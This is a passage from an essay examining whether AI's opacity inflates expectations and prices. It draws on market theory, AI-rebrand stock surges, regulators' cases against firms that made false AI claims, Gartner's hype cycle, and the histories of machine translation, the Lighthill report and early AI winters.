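Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers know they cannot judge quality and have a fair idea of the average. A buyer who trusts a chatbot more because its explanations are long does not know this. The argument also assumes that sellers know more than buyers, but the developers of a language model may not know in advance how well it will do a customer's work. If neither side can tell good cars from bad, the owner in the example values an untested car at £10,000 and the buyer values it at £15,000, so they can agree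 on a price in between. Sellers can also offer a guarantee or a free trial. Opacity could therefore lower the price of AI or leave it about right, but would not push it up without some other cause.

### How optimists set a price

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller proposed that disagreement among investors can push a company's share price above their average estimate of its value, even if that average is correct. He explained the idea again in a chapter of *Short Selling* (Fabozzi, 2004).

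Suppose five investors think a share is worth 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160 dollars, an average of 100. The company has issued 200 shares, and each investor can afford to hold 100. At a price of 140, only the most optimistic investor will buy, so half of the shares go unsold. The price settles at 130, where the second most optimistic investor will buy the rest. The other three think this is too much, but they own no shares to sell and can only stay away.

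If the pessimists could sell short, they could lower the price instead of just staying away. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. This increases the number of shares that investors must be willing to hold, because the buyer owns the borrowed shares while the lender still counts them as an investment. If the two pessimists borrowed and sold 100 shares, three investors would have to hold 300 between them, and the price would fall to 100.

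In the example, the pessimists have to sell short half as many shares as the company has issued. Actual short sales rarely approach that level. According to figures Miller cites, they averaged 2.8 percent of internet companies' shares in February 2000, near the height of the boom in those shares. Short selling is risky, since someone who sells at 130 and has to buy back at 300 loses more than the original price. Even short sellers who are right that a share is overvalued may run out of money before its price falls.

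Opacity could matter here because it makes people disagree. If the five estimates were closer together, at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the average would still be 100, but the price would be 110 instead of 130. Nobody can check today what an AI company will sell in five years, so estimates of its value may be far apart. In that case opacity would raise the price even if investors as a group did not expect too much, whereas the five-link chain requires that they do.

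Underpricing is harder to sustain. If most investors undervalue a company, the few who value it correctly can buy all of its shares. Miller calculates that 100,000 investors with 1,000 shares each could own all of a company with 100 million shares.

*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* adds that investors may pay more than they think a share is worth because they expect to sell it to someone more optimistic. An investor who thinks an AI share is worth 90 could therefore buy it at 130 and sell it at 150 without overrating AI.

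The evidence is mixed for Miller's theory that shares people disagree about will do badly later. Karl Diether and colleagues found in 2002 that shares earned less afterwards when analysts' forecasts were further apart. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, which uses a different measure of disagreement, reports that shares with more disagreement earned more. Anna Scherbina found that disagreement was followed by lower returns even among the large American companies in the S&P index, whose shares are easier to sell short, so a shortage of short sellers may not be the cause. If Miller is right, his theory should apply best to small companies whose shares are hard to borrow, and to start-ups that are not on the stock market, which pessimists can hardly bet against. It should apply less to a giant such as the chip maker Nvidia.

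### New names for old companies

Investors sometimes react to a company's name. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose an average of 74 percent more than expected given the market. The gain was about as large for companies that did little business on the internet as for those that did a lot. Earlier researchers had found gains of less than 2 percent after ordinary name changes.

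The three researchers found no sign that the gains faded, but they studied shares bought before the crash of 2000. After the crash, according to Rau's website, companies hurried to remove ".com" from their names, and investors rewarded them for that too. It is hard to see how investors' understanding of the internet could explain both reactions. They seem to have been following fashion, or guessing that other investors would.

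AI has produced at least one case as striking. On 15 April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would rent out computing power for AI, a business in which it had no history (Wahba, 2026, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*). Yahoo Finance's *Allbirds Stock Soars Nearly 600%* reports that the company planned to call itself NewBird AI and raise $50 million, and that its market value rose from $21.7 million to $159 million in one day. According to Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day*, Allbirds had been worth more than $4 billion in 2021. Its yearly revenue had since fallen from $298 million to $152 million, and it had closed its full-price American shops.

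Investors did not need to understand AI to see that Allbirds had not yet done any work in it. Miller's theory explains the case better than opacity does, because the company was so small that a few enthusiasts could set its price. Even after the rise, about 16,000 people with $10,000 each could have owned all of it. Some buyers may have planned to sell the same afternoon.

Wider counts suggest that such gains often shrink. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* reports that the *Financial Times* found at least 27 companies on American stock markets that had taken AI names since 2023. At its peak, their combined value was $8.7 billion, or 106 percent, higher than in the week before they announced the change. They later lost more than half of that gain, and seven ended up worth less than before. However, anything measured from its peak will seem to have fallen,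 and these companies might have declined under any name, since many change their names because they are in trouble. GMT8 Press describes an analysis of 870 companies that changed their names since 2017, in which share prices were on average 18 percent lower a year later.

Keenable also lists studies of companies that added "blockchain", the technology behind Bitcoin, to their names. In the largest, of 82 companies in 13 countries, a 32 percent gain the next day had shrunk to 3.5 percent after 30 days. A new name can also reflect a real change of business. Interactive Brokers' *AI Rebrands* (2026) gives the example of Cipher Digital, one of several former cryptocurrency miners that now provide computing for AI, a service large technology companies are willing to pay for. In July 2026 it judged that AI name changes had not reached the level of the dot-com boom.

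### False claims about AI

Some buyers pay too much because the seller lies to them. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to help predict which companies would do well, but the SEC found that the firm did not have the AI it claimed to have. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

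That September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In another case, the FTC accused Ascend Ecom of taking at least $25 million from people by promising that AI would help them earn a steady income from online shops.

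Workado advertised that its program could tell with 98 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. In a 2025 case, the FTC said that independent testing had found the program only 53 percent accurate on general writing, hardly better than chance. A customer who believed the advertisement would have overestimated the program's accuracy on such writing by 45 percentage points. Even someone who understood neural networks could have made this error without testing the program themselves.

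In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that AI completed purchases on the app without human help. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of workers in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

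If the charges are true, Nate's investors were mistaken about its costs, though its customers, who expected the app to buy a pair of shoes and often got them, did not necessarily overrate it. A program that can handle 1,000 purchases can handle a million for little more, but a call centre needs far more staff to do the same. The SEC made a similar finding in January 2025 about Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The company had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

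These deceptions relied on secrecy, and an investor who visited the call centre would have understood how Nate worked. Besides costing buyers money, dishonest sellers can drive away honest ones, as Akerlof pointed out, because buyers who fear being cheated offer everyone less. After the Nate case, a start-up whose shopping program really worked might have found it harder to raise money.

### Whether AI companies cost too much

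24/7 Wall St.'s *A Shoe Company Rebranded as an AI Firm* (2026) reports one analyst's view that the jump in Allbirds shares was a warning of a bubble, but contrasts that jump with the sales of the large companies that supply most of the computing power for AI. Nvidia had revenue of $68.1 billion in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, 73 percent more than a year earlier, and $62.3 billion of it came from equipment for data centres. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, was growing by 24 percent a year.

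Internet companies were much weaker financially in 1999. Miller describes a group of internet shares that Anthony and Michael Perkins urged readers to sell that year. The companies were worth $410 billion together, 27 times their yearly sales of $15.2 billion, and were losing more than $3 billion. Before adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's sales in a single quarter were more than four times the group's yearly sales.

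One argument that AI shares are in a bubble is that much of Nvidia's revenue comes from other technology companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, planned to invest between $175 billion and $185 billion in 2026, mainly in equipment and buildings for AI, and Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion across its whole business. This spending shows that the companies expect people to pay for AI, which is weaker evidence of demand than people already paying for it. If $200 billion of equipment lasts five years, its owner has to earn $40 billion a year from it to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or staff.

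Some evidence suggests that business customers were slow to benefit. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 report that 95 percent of organisations had seen no return on their spending on generative AI. But a project may show no return in its first year and pay off in its third, and many firms don't measure returns well enough to notice a modest one. AI has also improved a great deal since that report. If customers' gains have grown as quickly as the respondents to METR's survey believe, the spending may turn out to have been too low.

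The evidence of overpricing is therefore much stronger for small companies with new names than for the giants. But a company with large and growing sales can still be overpriced, because its share price depends on how much growth investors already expect. In March 2000 investors paid about $80 a share for Cisco, which made much of the equipment that the internet ran on. They were right that the internet would become enormous and that Cisco would sell a lot more equipment. The shares still lost more than four-fifths of their value in the next three years and did not close above their old peak until December 2025, by which time Cisco's yearly revenue had roughly tripled.

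## The hype cycle and Amara's law

People who bought Cisco shares in March 2000 were right about the internet in the long run but badly wrong about the next few years. Roy Amara, a forecaster who was president of the Institute for the Future, said that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This saying is known as *Amara's law*. The *hype cycle* is a supposed sequence in which expectations of a new technology rise too high, collapse and slowly recover.

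Amara's law compares forecasts with results at two dates, while the hype cycle describes how expectations change over time. People often confuse them, but either can hold without the other. For example, everyone might forecast that a new service will have 10,000 users after two years and 30,000 after six. If it starts with 1,000 users and that number doubles every year, it will have 4,000 after two years and 64,000 after six. Amara's law then holds, even if nobody changes the forecast and expectations neither peak nor collapse. Conversely, expectations of a gadget may soar, collapse and recover even though it never does more than people first forecast.

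### The long wait for GPS

Brooks illustrates Amara's law with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so that its forces could place bombs precisely. They first used the system in combat in 1991, with promising results, but many in the military distrusted it throughout the 1990s, and the programme repeatedly came close to cancellation. The military did not generally accept that GPS was useful until the early 2000s.

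By 2017 GPS was used for far more than guiding bombs. Watches recorded which side of the street a runner was on, farmers used GPS to decide where in a field to plant different seeds, and electricity companies used it to keep the grid synchronised. GPS signals that bounced off the ground even showed how moist the soil was.

Lay observers had little to do with either error. The early hopes came from a military programme whose engineers knew how the satellites worked. According to Brooks, those engineers could not have imagined how small and cheap a receiver would become.

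Amara's law is hard to test because it gives no dates. If a technology still disappoints after 15 years, a believer can reply that the long run has not begun. Brooks conceded that people do not underestimate every technology in the long run, but he thought they were probably underestimating AI in the long run, after overestimating it in the 1960s, the 1980s and again in 2017. In the same essay he ridiculed a forecast that robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. That forecast may be absurd, but it gives dates, so anyone can check it by counting the workers in 2037.

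### Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. Linden and Fenn (2003) describe its stages in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity, but usually only prototypes exist. |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Start-ups crowd in with expensive first products that need a lot of adapting. Hardly anyone has adopted the technology. |
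| Trough of Disillusionment | Some early trials fail publicly and the press loses interest. Some makers close or merge, while others improve their products. |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Better products appear, and customers learn where the technology is useful. |
| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream use begins, typically once about 30 percent of the intended customers have adopted the technology. |

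Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis of their chart "visibility", but Gartner, summarizing its 2025 AI chart, says the axis measures expectations. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a technology causes a fatal accident and becomes more visible while people expect less of it. Neither version of the axis measures attribution error.

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where to place each technology on the curve. Early on they go mainly by the amount of hype, and later by how mature the technology seems. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* adds that they consider stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries. But the curve they use is the same every year. Even a technology that became steadily more popular would be placed on a line with a peak and a trough, so the charts alone cannot show that technologies follow the curve.

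Linden and Fenn also allow for many exceptions. Instant messaging and text messages became widely used without a peak or a trough. "Ghost" technologies stall, others become extinct, and "phoenix" technologies, which they say include AI, cycle between enthusiasm and disillusionment. They expected a normal technology to take five to eight years and a slow one up to two decades. This much latitude makes it hard to say what historical evidence would count against the theory, although they also write that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment.

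### Testing the curve

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) tested the hype cycle against data that Gartner's analysts do not control. They studied the firm's energy charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and selected tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles to measure visibility and online searches to measure interest. After comparing the results with Gartner's procedure, they wrote that they had to "strongly criticize" the procedure and urged the firm to base its charts on a mathematical model.

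Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found that the evidence did not consistently fit Gartner's reports. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology has all three.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), technology investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts of emerging technologies. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, more than 50 appeared in only one year. Mullany judged that only a handful moved through the cycle even somewhat predictably from start to finish.

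The Economist extended his work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. It also found that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

Together, the two estimates imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough. If 50 out of 100 enter it and 40 percent of those recover, 20 complete the cycle. The 50 that never enter the trough either succeed or fade away. On these figures, a technology that enters the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover.

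The percentages are rough because they depend on Gartner's placements and on judgements about what counts as a slump. For example, Mullany listed cloud computing among the few technologies that had followed the cycle, but The Economist cited it as one that succeeded with "no euphoria and no bust".

In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared three technologies in more detail: internet telephone calls, gene therapy and materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. They concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot, and that how well a field survives disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another. For example, a gene therapy trial may fail while doctors and patients still believe that repairing genes will one day cure diseases.

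### Why the curve seems familiar

The curve is popular even though so few technologies follow it, probably in part because people remember the ones that did. British investors put fortunes into railways in the 1840s and lost much of the money in a crash, but the companies had raised enough to build lines across the country. Telecoms firms laid fibre-optic cable during the internet boom, and it carried the traffic of the following decades. Histories of technology rarely cover inventions that disappeared, and inventions that spread without a crisis make less interesting stories.

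Imagin­e­d from 2050, a writer might look back on 100 technologies and pick out the important ones that once disappointed people. On The Economist's figures, 50 of the 100 would have disappointed people, but only the 20 that recovered would have become important enough for the writer to notice. Because the writer sees only disappointing technologies that recovered, disappointment will seem to lead to success.

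Researchers can lose track of technologies in the same way. Gartner removes entries from its charts, splits them or merges them with others. According to BigDATAwire, generative AI was on one Gartner chart in 2024 but was gone a year later. Anyone following only that chart might have counted the technology as a failure.

The railway and internet booms also suggest how the two halves of Amara's law could be connected. Investors who expected quick profits paid for tracks and cables that more cautious people would not have built so soon. Their short-run error may have helped produce the long-run effects that later observers underestimated.

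### Whether opacity causes the peak

Linden and Fenn write that, at the start of the cycle, companies "know nothing about a technology" and so cannot make informed judgements about it. They mean that companies do not know its costs and benefits, which a company can learn by trying the technology, even if nobody there knows how it works. Their remark therefore does not support the claim that opacity makes people expect too much.

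People have also had high hopes for technologies that were easy to understand. An investor in the 1840s could watch steam push a piston and the piston turn a wheel. Charles Darwin and the philosopher John Stuart Mill, neither of them easily mystified, both bought railway shares. But investors could not foresee how many passengers would use a line or how many rival lines would open. Text messaging, by contrast, spread without much fanfare, although few users could have explained how a message reached the right phone.

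So opacity is neither necessary nor sufficient for hype. Linden and Fenn attribute the first peak mainly to media speculation about what a technology could do. For AI, they also mention a science-fiction-style fascination that far exceeds its actual abilities. Opacity might help this fascination last, because readers who cannot follow the technical details have little to check an article against.

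### Promises that become obligations

Since the 1990s sociologists have studied the effects of expectations as well as their accuracy. In a 2006 review of this work, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente describe how expectations shape the development of technology. Promises attract money, researchers and partners, and help people who have never met coordinate their plans.

Van Lente had earlier described how a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers say that a technology could do something useful, and a funding body or company accepts this and pays for the work. The promise then goes into plans and contracts as a target, others begin to rely on it, and the researchers now have to deliver it.

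A standard example is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel. In 1965 he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and he later changed this to every two years. Chip makers planned new products around the forecast because they expected their rivals to meet it. The forecast came true for decades partly because chip makers worked hard to achieve it.

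The same process can produce disappointment without anyone misunderstanding the technology. Say two laboratories apply for one grant, and both privately think their work will take five years. One tells the funder five years and the other says two. The funder chooses the second, and officials record a failure after two years. The technology arrives in the fifth year, as both laboratories had expected. The funder may have known that applicants exaggerate, but could not tell by how much.

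In this account, inflated promises often come from people who understand the technology well and need money to develop it, not from the lay observers who may believe them. Better technical education would not remove their reason for exaggerating, which is that a rival might promise more.

### Who is most certain

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute in the early 1970s over whether a physicist had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. He summed up what he found as "distance lends enchantment". The scientists closest to the experiments knew how much the results depended on delicate equipment and personal judgement, while people further away saw only the conclusions, which seemed more certain to them than to those in the laboratory.

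Donald MacKenzie found a different pattern among people involved with American nuclear missiles. His 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy* describes how the engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew their weaknesses. Officials who relied on the missiles but did not produce the figures were more confident. People further removed, who had no stake in the missiles or favored an alternative such as bomber aircraft, also had doubts. They pointed out, for instance, that test missiles flew from California into the Pacific, not over the North Pole as they would in a war with the Soviet Union.

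MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty that is high for the makers, low for committed users and high again for outsiders. He called the dip in the middle the *certainty trough*. The curve was a sketch based on his interviews and reading, with no numbers on its axes.

| | Makers | Committed users | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about lay observers | Expect about the right amount | Expect too much if they lack technical knowledge | Expect too much |
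| Collins | Least certain | More certain | Most certain |
| MacKenzie | Uncertain | Most certain | Uncertain |

Someone can be certain that a program will fail, or doubt a figure that turns out to be too low, so certainty and high expectations are different. But the three accounts do disagree about outsiders, and the studies by Tully and colleagues fit MacKenzie's account best. In those studies, people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable.

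METR's research gives mixed support. Its own staff, who knew the results of its first trial, reported smaller gains from AI than any other group it surveyed, as Collins might have predicted for people close to the evidence. In that trial, however, machine-learning experts overestimated the benefits of AI even more than the developers using it did. Neither Collins nor MacKenzie would expect that if the experts count as makers. But the experts had not worked on the developers' projects, so they may have been close to the technology but far from the work it was meant to help with.

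In a direct test, researchers would ask makers, users and outsiders to predict how often the same AI system will succeed at the same tasks, and to say how sure they are of each prediction. The researchers could then see whether the most confident group also overrates the system most.

### Generative AI on the charts of 2025 and 2026

In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Gartner had placed generative AI past the peak of the hype cycle and heading for the trough, and warned that investment could dry up. In March 2025, John-David Lovelock of Gartner (2025) said that expectations of generative AI's capabilities were falling because many early projects had failed. Yet in the same announcement, Gartner forecast that spending on generative AI would rise by 76.4 percent in 2025, to $644 billion. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that Gartner's 2025 AI chart showed generative AI in the Trough of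 Disillusionment.

The technology itself improved quickly that year. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than two hours for GPT-5, released in August. In July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had solved four and needed up to three days for some of them.

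Gartner's analysts may have been right about the mood. Only 43 percent of organisations told the firm that their data was ready for AI, and a better model will not by itself clean up a company's customer records. But the trough was a poor guide to what the models could do. The models were improving, so someone whose expectations fell with the mood could have gone from overrating them to underrating them.

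By 2026 Gartner had several charts for AI, and different uses of the same models were at different stages. The journalist Chi-gyu Hwang, citing The Register, writes that none of the 30 technologies on the generative AI chart had reached the plateau. Applications such as coding assistants and video generators were still on the Slope of Enlightenment, although more than half of their target markets had adopted them. Under the 2003 rule, they should have reached the plateau at about 30 percent adoption. In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner calls large language models the most mature technology on that chart and expects assistants such as ChatGPT to reach the plateau soon.

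Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* placed AI agents, which use such models to carry out multi-step tasks, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Only 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents, but more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Gartner (2026) also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. Those cancellations would disappoint the companies, but a company could cancel a project over cost even if the agent did everything expected of it.

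Kitson (2026), in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, reports that spending on all kinds of AI was still forecast to rise, to $2.7 trillion. METR's later trial gave weak evidence that newer tools were helping developers more. Gartner wrote in October 2026 that concerns about generative AI had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and worth the money.

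## AI winters: what ended the earlier booms

An *AI winter* is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall after it fails to meet expectations. Histories usually count two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, with the collapse of machine translation in the 1960s as a prelude. In each case, governments or companies funded AI on the strength of large promises and later withdrew their money, so these episodes are a good test of how much opacity contributed to the booms and busts.

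### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed a Russian sentence in Latin letters, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page, and other newspapers wrote of an electronic brain. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) quotes Léon Dostert, the head of Georgetown's language institute, who thought machines might be translating important kinds of text in several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence".

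The program used six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". The dictionary listed both meanings, along with a code that made the computer check the word's ending. If the ending had the code 221, the computer chose the first meaning, and if it had 222, the second. The ending *-a* had the code 222, so the computer chose "angle". Using another rule, it translated the ending itself as "of" and put that before the noun.

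The method was public. People who knew no Russian had tested the rules by hand on cards, and one magazine article listed all six. A careful reader could have understood the program completely and still not have known how well it would translate other sentences, because its makers had chosen the sentences and built the program to fit them. One newspaper reported a projection that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had needed one rule for about every 42 words, so each rule would have had to cover nearly five times as many.

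The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation for about a decade, mainly hoping to read Russian documents faster and more cheaply. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. The committee wrote in its report, *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966), that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

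The committee printed samples of recent machine translations. One program could not choose between two meanings of a Russian word, so its list of plants included "onion/bow". In tests with physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine translations scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than people who read a human translation, and they read 21 percent more slowly. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations.

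ALPAC also saw little need for a machine. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 of them in an average month. The committee estimated that the country spent about $22 million a year on translation, and that the government had spent $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related subjects. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million or $13 million, since much of the rest probably went on computer equipment. A machine that worked as promised might have repaid either sum within a few years, but the agencies were wrong to think that such a machine was close.

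The American government then largely stopped funding machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) wrote that ALPAC might help give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But the report did not cause all the cuts. Hutchins points out that the Georgetown project had received no funding since 1963, while projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas lasted into the 1970s. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, even recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic research into computers and language.

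Two of ALPAC's members had worked on machine translation themselves and lost faith in it, so this boom was not ended by lay observers. The committee may have been too harsh. It remarked that the translations from 1954 read better than the new samples, but Hutchins objects that the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its makers had picked, while the newer programs, some still experimental, were given ordinary scientific prose.

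### What the founders of AI forecast

The boldest forecasts of the period came from people who were building the programs. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture, written with Allen Newell and later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), to a society of operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve how organisations run. Simon and Newell announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and forecast that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein). They also forecast that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" (reproduced in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*).

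Simon went further in 1960, claiming that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this claim in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 1967, according to an online history called *The Lighthill Report*, Minsky predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

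In a 1957 lecture, Simon and Newell predicted that by 1967 a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Both forecasts missed their deadline by decades. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, and AI has now also discovered and proved such a theorem.

People who knew the task may have judged AI more accurately than people who knew the technology. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". Similarly, in METR's first trial, the machine-learning experts overestimated how much AI would help by more than the developers who knew the work did.

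The founders also had financial reasons to sound hopeful. Early AI produced almost nothing anyone could sell, so, Haigh argues, the field's health depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. The largest sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, was a former faculty member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rather than a lay observer. He funded well-connected groups there and elsewhere without asking them to compete for the money or promise particular results.

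### Lighthill's report and the cuts of the 1970s

Edinburgh was the leading British centre for AI in the 1960s. Its Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, under Donald Michie, had a large grant from the Science Research Council and was trying to build robots that could see and handle objects. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), by the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised. The researchers were also asking for expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion.

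Lighthill wrote his survey, the first part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), from the view of "a lay person after two months spent looking through the literature". He divided AI into three kinds of work. One tried to automate practical tasks such as reading print, and another used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Lighthill thought both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. The third, building robots, was supposed to connect the other two. Progress there had been so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

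Specialists had been much more hopeful. As late as 1972, respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that it could exceed human intelligence by 2000.

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the *combinatorial explosion*. Suppose a program plans by trying every possible sequence of actions, with ten to choose from at each step. It must try 100,000 sequences to plan five steps and ten billion to plan ten. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further in the same time. So a program that can stack a few blocks on a table may fail in a kitchen, no matter how well its makers understand it.

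He observed that programs did better when their makers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one problem. His example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. The next boom in AI grew out of programs like it.

The self-described lay person was less hopeful than the specialists, the opposite of what we would expect if opacity makes people expect too much. He was too pessimistic about machine recognition of handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach" but which banks and post offices were using by the 1990s.

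Lighthill may not have been as independent as he seemed. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the research council steered him from the start, and that he had long believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The laboratory's leaders were already quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers. One of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill in print and left Edinburgh in 1974.

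Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. By 1979 Edinburgh's new Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). In the abstract of his talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Alan Bundy, who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, blames the report for a drastic reduction in funding across the world.

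The American cuts had another cause. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose. According to Haigh, Congress was responding to Vietnam-era fears that the military had too much power over university research. The agency, now called DARPA, began to attach more conditions to its money. Under the new law a laboratory could lose its grant even if its programs worked as promised.

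### Whether the 1970s were a winter

The usual story of a first AI winter is based on these cuts and on the memories of people who lived through them. Haigh accepts that the cuts happened but denies that the field as a whole shrank. He argues that the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, such as those at MIT and Stanford, whose researchers and graduates were the most likely to give speeches and write memoirs. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him, summarises his view as a funding "frost" at those laboratories while AI research grew elsewhere.

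His main evidence is the membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what were supposedly the darkest years, it had 3,500. It therefore grew about 23 percent a year after 1973, compared with about 19 percent a year in the four years before Lighthill's report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one member in eleven belonged to the AI group.

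Haigh also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books. Its use stalled in the mid-1960s, usually described as a golden age, and then grew steadily through the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and two years later American researchers founded their own association. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, his next column for the same magazine, Haigh adds that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977.

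Membership is a better measure of interest than of money, since someone can join a society after losing a grant. Some of the growth may have come from the rise of computing in general. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. Haigh calls his figures a first step. Supporters of the usual story have good evidence about particular laboratories but much less about everyone else. A yearly total of worldwide AI spending would help, but neither account includes one.

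If an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall, Britain came close to having one in the 1970s. The field as a whole did not, because interest in it was growing. The claim that disappointment drives funding away, which is the last step in the chain, therefore has one fewer supporting case than the usual history suggests.

### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

Nobody disputes the boom and collapse of the 1980s. The boom began with *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying written if-then rules. For example, a computer manufacturer might use the rule "if an order includes a disk drive but no cable to connect it, then add a cable."

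Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, one of the makers of DENDRAL, promoted a method in which a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer could trace the rules that had led to it and ask the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional.

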